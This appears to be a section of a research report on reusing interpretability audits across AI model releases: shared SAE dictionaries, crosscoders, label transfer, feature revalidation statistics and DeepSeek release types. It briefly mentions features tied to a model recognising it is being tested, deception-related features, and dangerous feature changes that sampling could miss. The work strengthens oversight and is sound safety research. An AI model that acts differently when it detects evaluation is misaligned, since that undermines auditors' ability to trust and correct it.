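A new dictionary breaks the link between the old labels and their features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to avoid this by having several models share one numbered list of features, with new models added later.

The researchers started with four base models from different developers, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of tokens that covered the same text and took each model's activations at the end of each stretch. They collected activations at 4 million such positions in educational web pages, from a layer about 85% of the way through each model.

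Each model $m$ has its own encoder and decoder for the same 32,768 features. As in a crosscoder, feature 8319 has a separate direction in every model but keeps its number. At each position, the models choose together which 128 features to keep, based on the strengths $a_m$ that their encoders compute:

$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

Dividing by $\|a_m\|$ gives each model equal weight in choosing the features. The models' activations differ in size by up to three orders of magnitude, and without this step Gemma had 93% of the weight. Each model then reconstructs its own activations from its own strengths for the chosen features.

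Two further parts of the training keep the numbering meaningful. First, each model's strengths, after rescaling, must also reconstruct the other models' activations, which pushes feature 8319 towards the same concept in all of them. Second, half of the time, the training chooses the features from a single random model's activations, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with only one model running. With this second step, the dictionary explained 73% of the variation in Gemma's activations when the features were chosen from Gemma alone, compared with only 16% in an earlier, smaller experiment without it.

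With features selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in activations, almost as much as the 83.1% explained by dictionaries dedicated to a single model. The median correlation between a feature's strengths in two models was 0.785, compared with 0.43 when the researchers paired each feature with its best match from a separately trained dictionary.

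Auditors could save work on features like 8319, which they would need to label only once for all four models. It is active on about 50 of every 100,000 tokens, and in each model its 15 strongest activations are on the word "free" in the same 15 pieces of text.

### Attaching a new model to the frozen dictionary

A release audit needs a further step, because the new model doesn't exist when auditors build the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze the four original models' encoders and decoders and trained only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the new model. The training target was the features selected from the original models for the same text, but half of the time the features were selected from the new model instead. Most of these runs took less than an hour on one graphics card.

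To test this, the researchers left out each of the four models in turn, built a dictionary from the other three, and attached the missing one. Each attached model's reconstruction reached 0.97 to 0.98 of the quality of a dedicated dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B, which processes most of its context differently from the original four, also reached 0.97, but only 0.43 when it was not trained to select dictionary features on its own.

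The test most like a release audit used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of a base model already in the dictionary. Its quality was 1.006 times that of a dedicated dictionary, which is effectively the same. Its features also behaved much like the originals, with a median correlation of 0.786 with the four base models. Fitting a linear map from the new model's activations to an existing model's was much less successful, with reconstruction reaching only 0.67 to 0.69 of dedicated quality in the two cases tested.

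This is good evidence that a labelled dictionary can remain useful for a model's successors, but the instruction-tuned test was easier than it looks because it used educational web pages rather than conversations. Instruction tuning mostly changes how a model behaves in conversation, so a dictionary could score 1.006 on web pages and still miss much of what changed. Like any old dictionary, the frozen one can also lack concepts that first appear in the new model, and auditors would need a crosscoder or a difference-SAE to find them. The study also included only one instruction-tuned model, and all of its models were small.

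### How many labels carry over

A feature that keeps its number may not fit its old label, so Ognev and colleagues tested the labels directly with FADE, a set of automatic metrics. Clarity measures whether a language model given only the label can write new text that activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether existing text that fits the label activates the feature, and purity measures whether the label separates text that strongly activates the feature from text that doesn't. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's strength changes the model's output in the way the label describes.

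The researchers sampled 100 features, from common to rare, and tried two ways of labelling them. Shared labelling gives each feature one label for all the models, written from the passages that activate it most strongly across them. Per-model labelling gives each feature a separate label for every model. They called a label clear if its clarity was at least 0.9.

Clear labels transferred well between models. When a shared label was clear for at least one model, its average clarity across all four models was 0.85. With per-model labelling, the clearest label for each feature averaged 0.89. These averages include the model on which the label qualified, so the averages for the other models alone must be a little lower.

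But few labels were clear in the first place. Under shared labelling, only 10.6% of label-model combinations (about 40) passed the threshold. Per-model labelling raised this to 21.7%, partly because it gave every feature four attempts. The dedicated dictionaries did no better, at 4.1 to 10.2%, so sharing the dictionary isn't the cause of the low rates. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found a similarly low rate with a different test, in which about 19% of 1,000 sampled features had a description good enough to predict the feature's behaviour.

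A strict threshold accounts for some of this. In a separate test, the researchers labelled each of 90 features once per model, using that model's strongest activations and without looking at the other models' labels. All four labels described the same concept for 88 of the 90 features. But the researchers had picked these features from a group already widely used and consistent across models, so the result is closer to a best case than an average.

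The low share of clear labels doesn't necessarily change the percentage saved, because a fresh audit would produce just as many unclear ones. But for most features, the old label is only a rough hint, and someone who needs to know what the feature represents still has to read the passages. Labels that a person has corrected, like the one for feature 462980 in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, are probably the most worth keeping, and they take the most work to replace.

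### Why a validation can expire when the label doesn't

The same experiments give a much less encouraging result for validation. Ognev and colleagues compared each feature's scores between pairs of models. The correlation for clarity was 0.93 with shared labels and 0.91 with the clearest per-model labels, so a feature with a clear label in one model nearly always had one in the others. The correlations for faithfulness were 0.37 and 0.46, so a feature's faithfulness in one model accounted for only 14 to 21% of the variation in another.

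Some of that gap may be measurement error, since faithfulness scores were low for every dictionary and the sample was small. But more direct tests also show a gap. For 280 features, the researchers added the feature's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose probability rose most. The median overlap for the same feature in two models was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched features. This understates the agreement because it misses translations. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3. Other features promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

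They also steered twelve labelled features while the models continued 16 prompts. At a moderate strength, the labelled concept appeared in an extra 30 to 42% of continuations, although the text became less coherent. Steering random features at the same strength had almost no effect. Features for geology and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, but those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in only three. An auditor who validated one of those three features in a model where it worked would have been wrong to assume that it worked in all four. Features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not steer any model at any strength.

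Those models came from different developers, and two releases from one developer should have more in common. Still, Anthropic often found that features' causal effects had changed during the post-training of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers also had difficulty finding a clear correlation between a feature's causal effect, as measured by steering, and how much its activation had shifted. This weakens the case for retesting only the features that have become more or less active. Anthropic doesn't report how many effects changed, so auditors can't use this finding to predict how many validations will fail.

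A feature can keep its meaning and lose its validation because the two depend on different parts of the model. The layers before the dictionary determine which text activates the feature, and the label describes that text. The layers after it determine what the activation does. Suppose $R(h)$ is a score for how likely the model is to refuse a request, given its activations $h$ at the dictionary's layer. Steering by strength $\alpha$ along the feature's direction $d$ changes that score by approximately

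$$\Delta R \approx \alpha\; d \cdot \nabla R(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla R(h)$ describes how sensitive the later layers are to a small change in each activation. In an invented case, $d \cdot \nabla R$ is 0.8 in the old model, so steering with a strength of 5 raises the refusal score by 4. Further training changes only the later layers and reduces $d \cdot \nabla R$ to 0.1, so the same steering now raises the score by 0.5. The feature still responds to the same text, and its direction has a cosine of 1 with the old one, so a diff at that layer would classify it as unchanged.

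Backup features can have a similar effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but have features that can write to several later layers. Gemma 2 2B averaged about 5,200 feature activations per prompt, but suppressing them one at a time had a measurable effect for only about 185. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, with other features compensating for the suppressed one. If further training gives a model a second feature that does the same job as an existing one, suppressing the original may no longer change anything, even though it still works as before.

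A good label doesn't guarantee an effect either. Paulo and colleagues found that features with high fuzzing scores tended to have slightly less interpretable effects when strengthened. One feature made a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. Auditors who carry over only well-labelled features could drop one like this, even though its effect is easy to describe.

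### Rechecking what carries over

A reasonable compromise between retesting everything and retesting nothing is to sort the carried-over features by risk, retest all the critical ones and sample the rest:

1. Before looking at the diff, list every feature that a safety conclusion in the old audit depends on. These are the critical features. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, they would include the directions linked to recognising tests.
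2. Repeat the full validation for every critical feature, with the original scenarios and with random directions as controls.
3. Run a shorter test on a random sample of the other carried-over features.
4. If a critical feature fails, reopen the conclusion that relied on it. If too many sampled features fail, take a larger sample or revalidate the whole group.

The right steering strength may differ in the new model, so copying the old one could make a working feature look as if it had failed. Paulo and colleagues define an intervention's strength as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. Auditors can adjust the steering until this figure matches its value in the old test, then check whether the behaviour changes as it did before.

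The test also needs controls that show the effect is specific. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found a direction related to explosives in a base model and suppressed it in the chat version. The chat model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request on that topic, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and still followed harmless instructions. This single example doesn't show how often effects survive post-training, but a recheck could use the same three comparisons.

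Auditors can adapt the token test from *SharedSAE* to check the sampled features, most of which nobody has validated. They strengthen each feature in both the old and the new model and compare which tokens become more likely. If both releases use the same tokenizer, differences in spelling and language should cause less trouble than they did between models from different developers. Auditors should decide in advance how little overlap counts as a failure, for example by running the test twice on the old model with different text.

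The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. If a fraction $p$ of the features would fail, the probability that $n$ random retests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% would fail, this probability has to be at most 5% when $p$ is 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

Auditors need 299 random retests without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of the features would fail. If the rate were 1% or higher, this result would happen less than 5% of the time. By the same standard, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 retests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 retests to show that the rate is below 1%. Auditors should choose the plan before they start.

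The result depends on how many real failures the short test detects. If it detects half of them, 299 clean results show only that the failure rate is below 2%. The sample must also be random, because if auditors choose features that are easy to test, the results apply only to those features.

The same sampling works for labels. Even writing and scoring new labels for 299 features to compare with the old ones would cost only about $7, at $0.0235 each. Auditors should expect some old labels to fail, so a plan that requires a perfect result makes less sense here. If 30 of the 299 old labels no longer fit, auditors can estimate that the same is true of about 10% of all carried-over labels, give or take 3.4 percentage points.

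Sampling often saves little effort on full validations because there are so few of them. The Sonnet 4.5 audit suppressed only fourteen chosen directions, and retesting all of them is simpler than sampling. Even with 1,000 validated features, auditors would need about 260 retests with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

Suppose auditors had validated 200 features of the old model, and the diff shows that 60 of them changed. Another 40 are unchanged but critical. The auditors fully validate these 100 features and run a short test on each of the other 100, which takes a tenth of the effort of a full validation. The total effort equals 110 full validations instead of 200, a saving of 45% on validation. If they didn't recheck any unchanged features, they would save 70%.

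### The rare change that sampling misses

A clean sample limits how many features could have changed their effects, but not how much harm the changed ones could do. If 20,000 features carry over, a failure rate just under 1% still allows almost 200 failures. If exactly one feature has changed in a dangerous way, a random sample of 299 has a 98.5% chance of missing it, and the auditors could still truthfully report a failure rate below 1%.

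Even if the sample includes the feature, the test may not reveal the change. A feature could have the same effect as before on ordinary text and a new effect only when the model has access to a company's payment system. Auditors would see the new effect only if they tested such a situation.

Failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because post-training deliberately alters safety-related behaviour. Sampling the riskier groups separately therefore helps. For example, if auditors retest a sample of 59 deception-related features and none fail, they can say that fewer than 5% of that group would fail, which may be more useful than a 1% limit for the whole dictionary.

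Sorting features by risk has a weakness, because the ranking comes from the old model. A feature that was harmless in the old model can have a dangerous effect in the new one, and the old audit would not have put it on the critical list. To find such features, auditors need to run a rough test on every carried-over feature.

The attribution method in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* might serve as that test. For two prompts that differ in one important respect, it multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the feature's direction and by the gradient of the output. Because the gradient reflects what later layers do with the feature, the score can change even when the activation doesn't. One forward and one backward pass give scores for all features, whereas testing them one at a time took more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt. Auditors could run this method on both releases with prompts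 about serious risks, then fully retest the features whose scores differ most.

The researchers used attribution to choose features within one model, not to compare releases. Attribution is also an approximation that can miss features that matter only in combination, and it depends on someone having thought of the right prompts. It would still be more likely than a random sample to reveal a rare, important change, and most of the extra resources needed would be compute.

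## How the saving depends on a shared pretrained base

When developers make a new model by training the old one further, most features keep roughly the same direction, so auditors can match them to the old audit with almost no effort. If developers instead pretrain the new model from scratch, auditors have to work out which features correspond and test those matches before they can reuse any labels or validations.

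### Four kinds of release

In the simplest kind of release, developers keep the pretrained base and change only the post-training. The old dictionary still works, perhaps after a little more training, so $X$ can fall to 1 or 2% of $D$ if auditors only want to follow the old features. The changed share $c$ is usually small, though $c_V$ can be much larger.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) illustrates how little matching this kind of comparison needs. The researchers trained a small SAE on a base model's activations, froze it, and applied it to every checkpoint as fine-tuning went on. At checkpoint $k$ they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts, giving $\bar{h}^{(k)}$, encoded the average as a list of feature strengths $z^{(k)}$, and measured the drift from the start:

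$$\Delta z^{(k)} = \frac{z^{(k)} - z^{(0)}}{\|\bar{h}^{(0)}\|}$$

The subtraction makes sense only if feature 17 represents the same thing at every checkpoint, which is plausible when the checkpoints share a base. Training the SAE took a few seconds on one graphics card, but its 256 features are far too few for an audit.

In continued pretraining, developers resume the first training run with more text, longer documents or images, and then post-train the model. The new model still inherits the old one's directions, but more of what it has learned is new. Adapting the dictionary should take more tokens, $c$ and $c_V$ should both rise, and old feature numbers are more likely to end up representing new concepts. The finding that 5 million tokens were enough to adapt a dictionary comes from chat fine-tuning, which usually changes a model much less.

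A new base of the same design has the same architecture and tokenizer as its predecessor, but its weights start from random numbers. Auditors therefore need a crosscoder or a learned map to compare the two models, so $X$ is usually at least as large as $D$. If auditors can match a fraction $m$ of the features to the old dictionary, the share without a usable label becomes $1-(1-c)m$. The layers that turn a feature into behaviour are also new, so auditors should repeat nearly every validation, which puts $n$ close to its maximum of $(1-c_V)V$.

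With a new design or tokenizer, auditors face all of this and more. The two models may split text differently, produce different numbers of activations per token and have different numbers of layers. In one comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of one model, which has 2,880 activations per token, with layer 16 of another, which has 4,096. Auditors may also have to write new software to collect the activations, but a fresh audit would need that too, so it doesn't change the amount of effort that diffing saves.

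### Why directions stop matching

Further training starts from a copy of the old weights and adjusts them, so a concept's direction has a starting point and usually stays near it. Pretraining from scratch has no such starting point. Suppose someone rotated all of a model's activations by a matrix $R$ and adjusted the weights to compensate. In most language models this would leave the outputs essentially unchanged, but every feature direction $d$ would become $Rd$. The lengths of the directions would stay the same, while their angles to another model's directions would not:

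$$\|R\,d^B\| = \|d^B\|, \qquad \cos(d^A, R\,d^B) \ne \cos(d^A, d^B) \text{ in general}$$

In two dimensions, if the new model is the old one rotated by 90 degrees, a concept that pointed along $(1, 0)$ in the old model points along $(0, 1)$ in the new one. The cosine between the two directions is 0, which would suggest a complete change even though the models differ only by a rotation.

The relative decoder norm therefore still carries some information when two models have separate bases, but the raw cosine carries almost none. This affects the changed share because $N_{altered}$ counts features with similar decoder norms and a low cosine, which would include nearly every shared feature when the bases are separate. Auditors should either leave out $N_{altered}$ or apply a learned map $Q$ to one model's direction before computing the cosine, as in $\cos(d^A, Q\,d^B)$.

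### A dense model and a mixture of experts

This problem affects how to read a result from *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026). A dense model passes every token through all the weights of a layer, while a layer in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains several smaller networks and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers trained one small model of each kind from scratch, with five layers and the same number of active parameters. They trained both on about a billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, code and simple stories, and then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer.

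A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although the cosine between their two directions was near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the method overestimates shared structure when two models differ a lot. They then switched to a crosscoder that designates some features as shared and forces each of them to have the same direction in both models. This version explained about 87% of the variance in the activations and produced these counts:

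| Group | Relative norm | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE only | below 0.3 | 910 | 3.9% |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82.1% |
| Dense only | above 0.7 | 3,226 | 14.0% |

The near-zero cosines that worried the researchers are weaker evidence against the shared features than they seem. The two models have separate coordinates, so even a truly shared feature would have a near-zero cosine.

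But the count of 18,940 still lacks support. A relative norm near 0.5 shows only that a feature helps reconstruct both models' activations. The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength for both models, so it can't show whether each model on its own would activate the feature on the same text. The researchers didn't examine what the features mean. The relative norms also had no clear gaps between the three groups, so moving the cutoffs would change the counts. Comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version do have such gaps.

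Forcing features to share a direction may have added another error. The designated features have a cosine of about 1 because the method makes them so. Some of the other features in the shared band had a cosine near $-1$, which is very unlikely by chance. One possible explanation is that they correct for the forced directions. Any two directions can be written as

$$d^A = s + e, \qquad d^B = s - e$$

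where $s$ is their average and $e$ is half their difference. A designated feature could supply $s$ in both models, while a second feature supplies $e$ in one and $-e$ in the other. One concept would then take up two places in the dictionary, and both would count as shared. Nobody has tested this, but it would also fit the researchers' finding that the designated features needed about 70% of the usual sparsity penalty, not the 10 to 20% that had worked for fine-tuned models.

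An auditor could use the experiment as a warning about method but not as an estimate of $c$ for separate bases, because the 18% exclusive share comes from one pair of tiny models and arbitrary cutoffs.

### Comparing full-sized models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken worked with larger models and checked what the features do. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They used both a standard crosscoder and their variant with reserved features, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC).

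They first had to pair up the activations, because one tokenizer might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Their program moves through both lists of tokens and, where two tokens differ, extends the shorter stretch until both cover the same characters. It keeps the activation at the last token of each stretch, since the model has processed the whole stretch by then. Auditors could apply the same procedure to stored activations. If they kept the text and run the new model on the same text, a new tokenizer doesn't necessarily force them to rerun the old model.

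In a test on 1,000 texts, the program aligned 99.2% of them for Llama and Qwen and 99.1% for the other pair. Seven of the eight Llama–Qwen failures were conversations, and six contained unusual characters such as box-drawing symbols or non-standard quotation marks. The program also skips special tokens, such as the markers around messages. Many of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 responded to those markers, so skipping them could hide a class of changes.

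The researchers trained each crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs. The DFC's dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the reserved sets and $S$ is the shared set, the main loss is

$$L = \Big\|a^A - \sum_{i \in E_A \cup S} f_i\,d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|a^B - \sum_{i \in E_B \cup S} f_i\,d_i^B\Big\|^2$$

A feature in $E_A$ doesn't appear in model B's error, so training has no reason to turn it into a shared one.

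The test of recall, the fraction of truly exclusive concepts a method finds, used synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model. Model B's concepts were passed through a random linear map to imitate separate coordinates. The DFC's advantage in recall was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as with real models. On Llama and Qwen, both methods explained 81.7% of the variance, so the reserved features didn't make the reconstruction worse.

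### Testing whether the match is real

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared part of the dictionary with directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour, which they had found in Llama by another method. They expressed each direction in terms of the ten shared features closest to it, then rebuilt it from the same features' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt directions produced much the same behaviour as in Llama. None of the three original directions was close to a single feature (the highest cosine was 0.38), so the crosscoder hadn't simply memorised them. They report examples of the steered behaviour, not success rates.

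Testing the exclusive features is harder. The researchers learned a linear map between the two models, using the stitching method of Chen and colleagues, and translated each feature into the other model. They then steered both models on three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects were. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature scores 5 if its effect doesn't transfer at all. The DFC's exclusive features had more scores of 5 than the standard crosscoder's 500 most one-sided features for each model.

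This score can't distinguish a concept the other model lacks from one that failed to translate. A random sample of features with a perfect score includes features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for marriage customs and the Django web framework in Qwen. Both models surely represent hiking trails. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that a feature is exclusive as a representation, and that the other model may still know the concept. This matters for the cost formula because an auditor who treats every exclusive feature as new will relabel and revalidate many familiar concepts.

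### What the comparison found, and the work it took

The DFC found real differences. One Qwen feature controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The unsteered model declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Other Qwen features cover Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, and a Llama feature makes the model assert American superiority. The most useful example for an auditor is a GPT-OSS-20B feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, because the researchers hadn't expected it. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the real work.

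They also found a Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and describe this as a replication in a separate model. The replication is not fully independent, because DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen3-8B base further. The result is better evidence that a politically important feature can survive another company's post-training, which is encouraging for audits of releases that share a base.

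Of the roughly 6,550 features reserved for each model, 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 251 and 351 of these as worth a closer look, and the researchers singled out five with clear effects on behaviour. Spending an hour on each of the 602 flagged features would take about 15 working weeks of auditor time. Many of the flagged features were effectively duplicates, since features for hacking, violence, sexual content and jailbreaking appeared in both models' exclusive sets. Both models refuse such requests in similar ways, so the researchers suspect they implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

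The list also varied from run to run, as separately trained dictionaries generally do. In three DFC runs that differed only in their random seed, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but those for Taiwan, Hong Kong, Chinese lending and American superiority each appeared in only two. If each run has a two-in-three chance of finding a given feature, three independent runs find it at least once with a probability of

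$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 96\%$$

Collecting the activations for one pair took three H100 chips about 24 hours, and each training run took one chip another 24 hours. Three runs would therefore take 144 chip-hours, compared with 96 for one run. At an assumed $10 per chip-hour, three runs would cost $1,440. Labelling probably costs more, since each experiment used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1. Even at an assumed cent per query, that adds $5,000 per experiment.

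The DFC is still not a good default for every release. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar features that appear in both exclusive sets, and they report that the method can struggle on such pairs. An adapted dictionary or a difference-SAE is a better choice for models that share a base, and the DFC for models that don't.

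### Joining a shared space

If every pair of models needs its own crosscoder, the work grows with each release. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) proposes connecting each model once to a common space called the Universal Activation Bus. The bus is a shared 3,072-dimensional space on which researchers can train any tool, whereas SharedSAE shares a numbered list of features.

The space was built from four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. Each model has an encoder adapter that maps its activations into the space and a decoder adapter that maps them back. All four models share two small networks that organise the space. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, and pulls the four representations of the same text together.

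The researchers then freeze everything and add a new model by training only its own adapter pair. If $z_{new}(x)$ is the new model's representation of a text $x$ and $\bar{z}(x)$ is the average of the four original models' representations, the training minimises

$$L = \|\text{reconstruction error}\|^2 + \|z_{new}(x) - \bar{z}(x)\|^2$$

The main test used OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers took its representation of a text and checked whether the nearest of 3,600 candidate representations from another model belonged to the same text. It did 88 to 90% of the time when they trained the adapters on 3,000 text positions, and 99.6% of the time with 10,000. Using 100,000 brought no real improvement. Training the adapters takes far less data than training a dictionary, even counting the roughly 200,000 activations used to normalise each model.

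Identifying a text is easier than preserving everything in the activations. The adapters recovered 70% of the variance in OLMo's normalised activations with 10,000 positions and 73% with 100,000, while the original four models reached at least 98%. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which don't all fit into the space's 3,072. Qwen3-14B, which is wider still, reached only 59%. A frontier model would probably need a much wider space. The training also pulls a new model towards the average of the old ones, so a concept that only the new model has may be lost.

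### The compatibility screen

These results apply only to models that passed a screen. Before building the bus, Kim, Mun and Han fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama-3.2-3B, using 40,000 matched positions. They then measured how often the map identified the right activation among 4,096. Four candidates scored between 98.6 and 99.6%. The other five, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, scored between 0.1 and 4.7%, far below the 50% threshold. Using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference gave the same split.

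Because of the gap, auditors can get a clear result from a test that needs little compute before they commit to a larger comparison. But a model may fail the screen because the map is too simple, not because it lacks common structure. Gemma-3-4B failed, for example, while SharedSAE worked well with the smaller Gemma-3-1B after rescaling its activations. A few extremely large activations could cause such a failure by spoiling the linear fit. The screen also changes how the DFC results should be read, since Llama and Qwen are among the families that match easily.

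Successive models from one developer may match better than models from different developers. The researchers attached ten more models from the four original families, and each identified the right text at least 99.9% of the time. They included SmolLM3-3B, from the generation after SmolLM2, and Qwen2.5-7B, from the generation before Qwen3. This is the closest evidence here to a release audit with a new base, although the families had already passed the screen.

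### Which tools survive the move

A match is useful only if the audit tools still work after it. Kim, Mun and Han trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the four original models to detect nine properties of a text, such as whether it is a harmful request or contains toxic language. They applied the unchanged probes to OLMo. The average score was 0.959 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.966 on the original models. The weakest result was for bias, at 0.853, although every original model had scored above 0.95.

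The paper also trained one SAE in the shared space, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time. On the same text, OLMo and each original model shared about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 (features active in both divided by features active in either). The shared SAE damaged the models' predictions 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as SAEs trained for each model separately. The paper's figure of 94 to 99% "utility retained" looks better because it is relative to the damage from erasing the activation completely.

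The researchers translated OLMo's activations into those of Qwen2.5-7B and used that model's existing natural language autoencoder to describe them. A classifier could identify the property from the descriptions 84.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for Qwen2.5's own activations. Accuracy was at least 86% for eight of the nine properties but only 6% for sentiment. The probes had detected sentiment in OLMo without trouble, so the information was lost during translation or description. Auditors who reuse a tool across bases should test it separately for each property they care about, since a good average can hide a failure on one.

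A last experiment supports repeating the validations. The researchers took an activation from the middle of one model, translated it for another model, and let that model's upper layers predict the next token. The prediction matched the receiving model's own 72 to 88% of the time, always more often than the two models normally agreed. When they sent an activation from Llama to Qwen, the output identified the model as Qwen. They replaced the activation at only one position and kept the rest of the receiving model's context, which favours the receiving model. Still, even a well-matched feature in a new model feeds into layers that the old audit did not cover.

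### How often releases share a base

The expected saving depends on how often each kind of release happens. DeepSeek's dated release list (DeepSeek, 2026) contains thirteen model releases from V3 in December 2024 to V4.1-Flash-1017 in October 2026, or twelve successors to V3. The list doesn't give each model's base, so much of the classification below is assumed from names, dates and sizes.

| Kind of release | DeepSeek releases | Number |
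|---|---|---|
| New post-training | R1, V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1 update, V3.2, V4-Pro (official), V4.1-Flash-1017 | 7 |
| Continued pretraining | V3.1, V3.2-Exp, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 3 |
| New base, same design | none | 0 |
| New design | V4 preview, V4.1-Flash | 2 |

The published sizes of the early releases are consistent with a shared base but don't prove one. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same size for V3-0324 and the same 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining as V3. The official V4-Pro came out less than four months after its preview. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reports improved agent capabilities, which new post-training could explain.

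The evidence for a new pretrained base is stronger for the two new designs. DeepSeek pretrained both V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens and changed the architecture. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, so the two can't share a base even though they were released on the same day. DeepSeek (2026) presents V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new architecture family, despite its minor version number, with new pretraining methods and 552 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a causal encoder-decoder, which uses different numbers of active parameters for reading and writing.

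Version numbers are therefore a poor guide to the kind of release, and so are the model names customers use in their requests. After the launch, DeepSeek temporarily redirected requests for V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, and it announced that it would do the same for V4-Pro from 14 September. A customer could keep the same model name in their software and receive a model with a different base and design.

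DeepSeek's pattern may not hold for other Chinese open-weight families such as Qwen and Kimi, and closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI seldom disclose whether a new release has a new base. Auditors with access to the activations can check by testing the old model's dictionary on the new model. If it reconstructs the activations well, the two models almost certainly share a base. Poor reconstruction is less conclusive, as with the first version of Gemma 2B.

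### The average saving

If $p_t$ is the fraction of releases of kind $t$, the average saving is

$$\bar{S} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t p_t\,C_{diff,t}}{\sum_t p_t\,C_{fresh,t}}$$

The table below reuses the earlier example, in which a fresh audit takes 100 units of effort: 20 for the dictionary, 20 for labels, 30 for validation and 30 for investigation. The inputs are assumptions informed by the evidence, not measurements.

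| Kind of release | Diff | Labels | Validation | Investigation | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New post-training | 21 | 2 | 17 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Continued pretraining | 22 | 6 | 21 | 30 | 79 | 21% |
| New base, same design | 25 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 97 | 3% |
| New design or tokenizer | 30 | 16 | 30 | 30 | 106 | −6% |

For new post-training, the diff takes one unit to adapt the old dictionary and 20 for a difference-SAE to look for new features. Auditors relabel 10% of features, and validation takes 55% of the full effort, as in the earlier plan that combined full retests with short ones. Continued pretraining raises relabelling to 30% and validation to 70%. For a new base, the diff requires a crosscoder with stored activations, plus two units to test the match. Auditors relabel 60% of features and repeat every validation. A new design also requires aligning tokens and running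 the crosscoder again, and it raises relabelling to 80%.

With a shared base, most of the saving comes from labels and validation, and little from compute. Skipping the search for new features would raise the saving for new post-training to 50%, but it would make the diff-based audit worse than a fresh one. The table assumes that a diff doesn't shorten the investigation. If a diff shortened it by a third, the saving in every row would rise by 10 percentage points, and a diff would save effort even for a new design.

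With DeepSeek's mix, the average saving is about 22%. Running a fresh audit whenever auditors expect a diff to take more effort raises the average to 23%. Uncertainty about the early releases doesn't change the average much. If all three cases of continued pretraining were new post-training, it would be 25%, and if they were new bases, it would be 18%. If a fresh audit of a new design took twice as much effort as the others, the average would fall from 23% to about 20%.

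The choice of which releases to audit makes a bigger difference. If auditors examined only V3.1, V3.2, V4 and V4.1, half of the comparisons would involve a new design and the average saving would be 10.5%. Auditing all twelve successors would save a higher percentage because many of them are small updates, but it would take about 930 units of effort, compared with about 360 for those four.

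## Testing the saving by running audits with and without a diff

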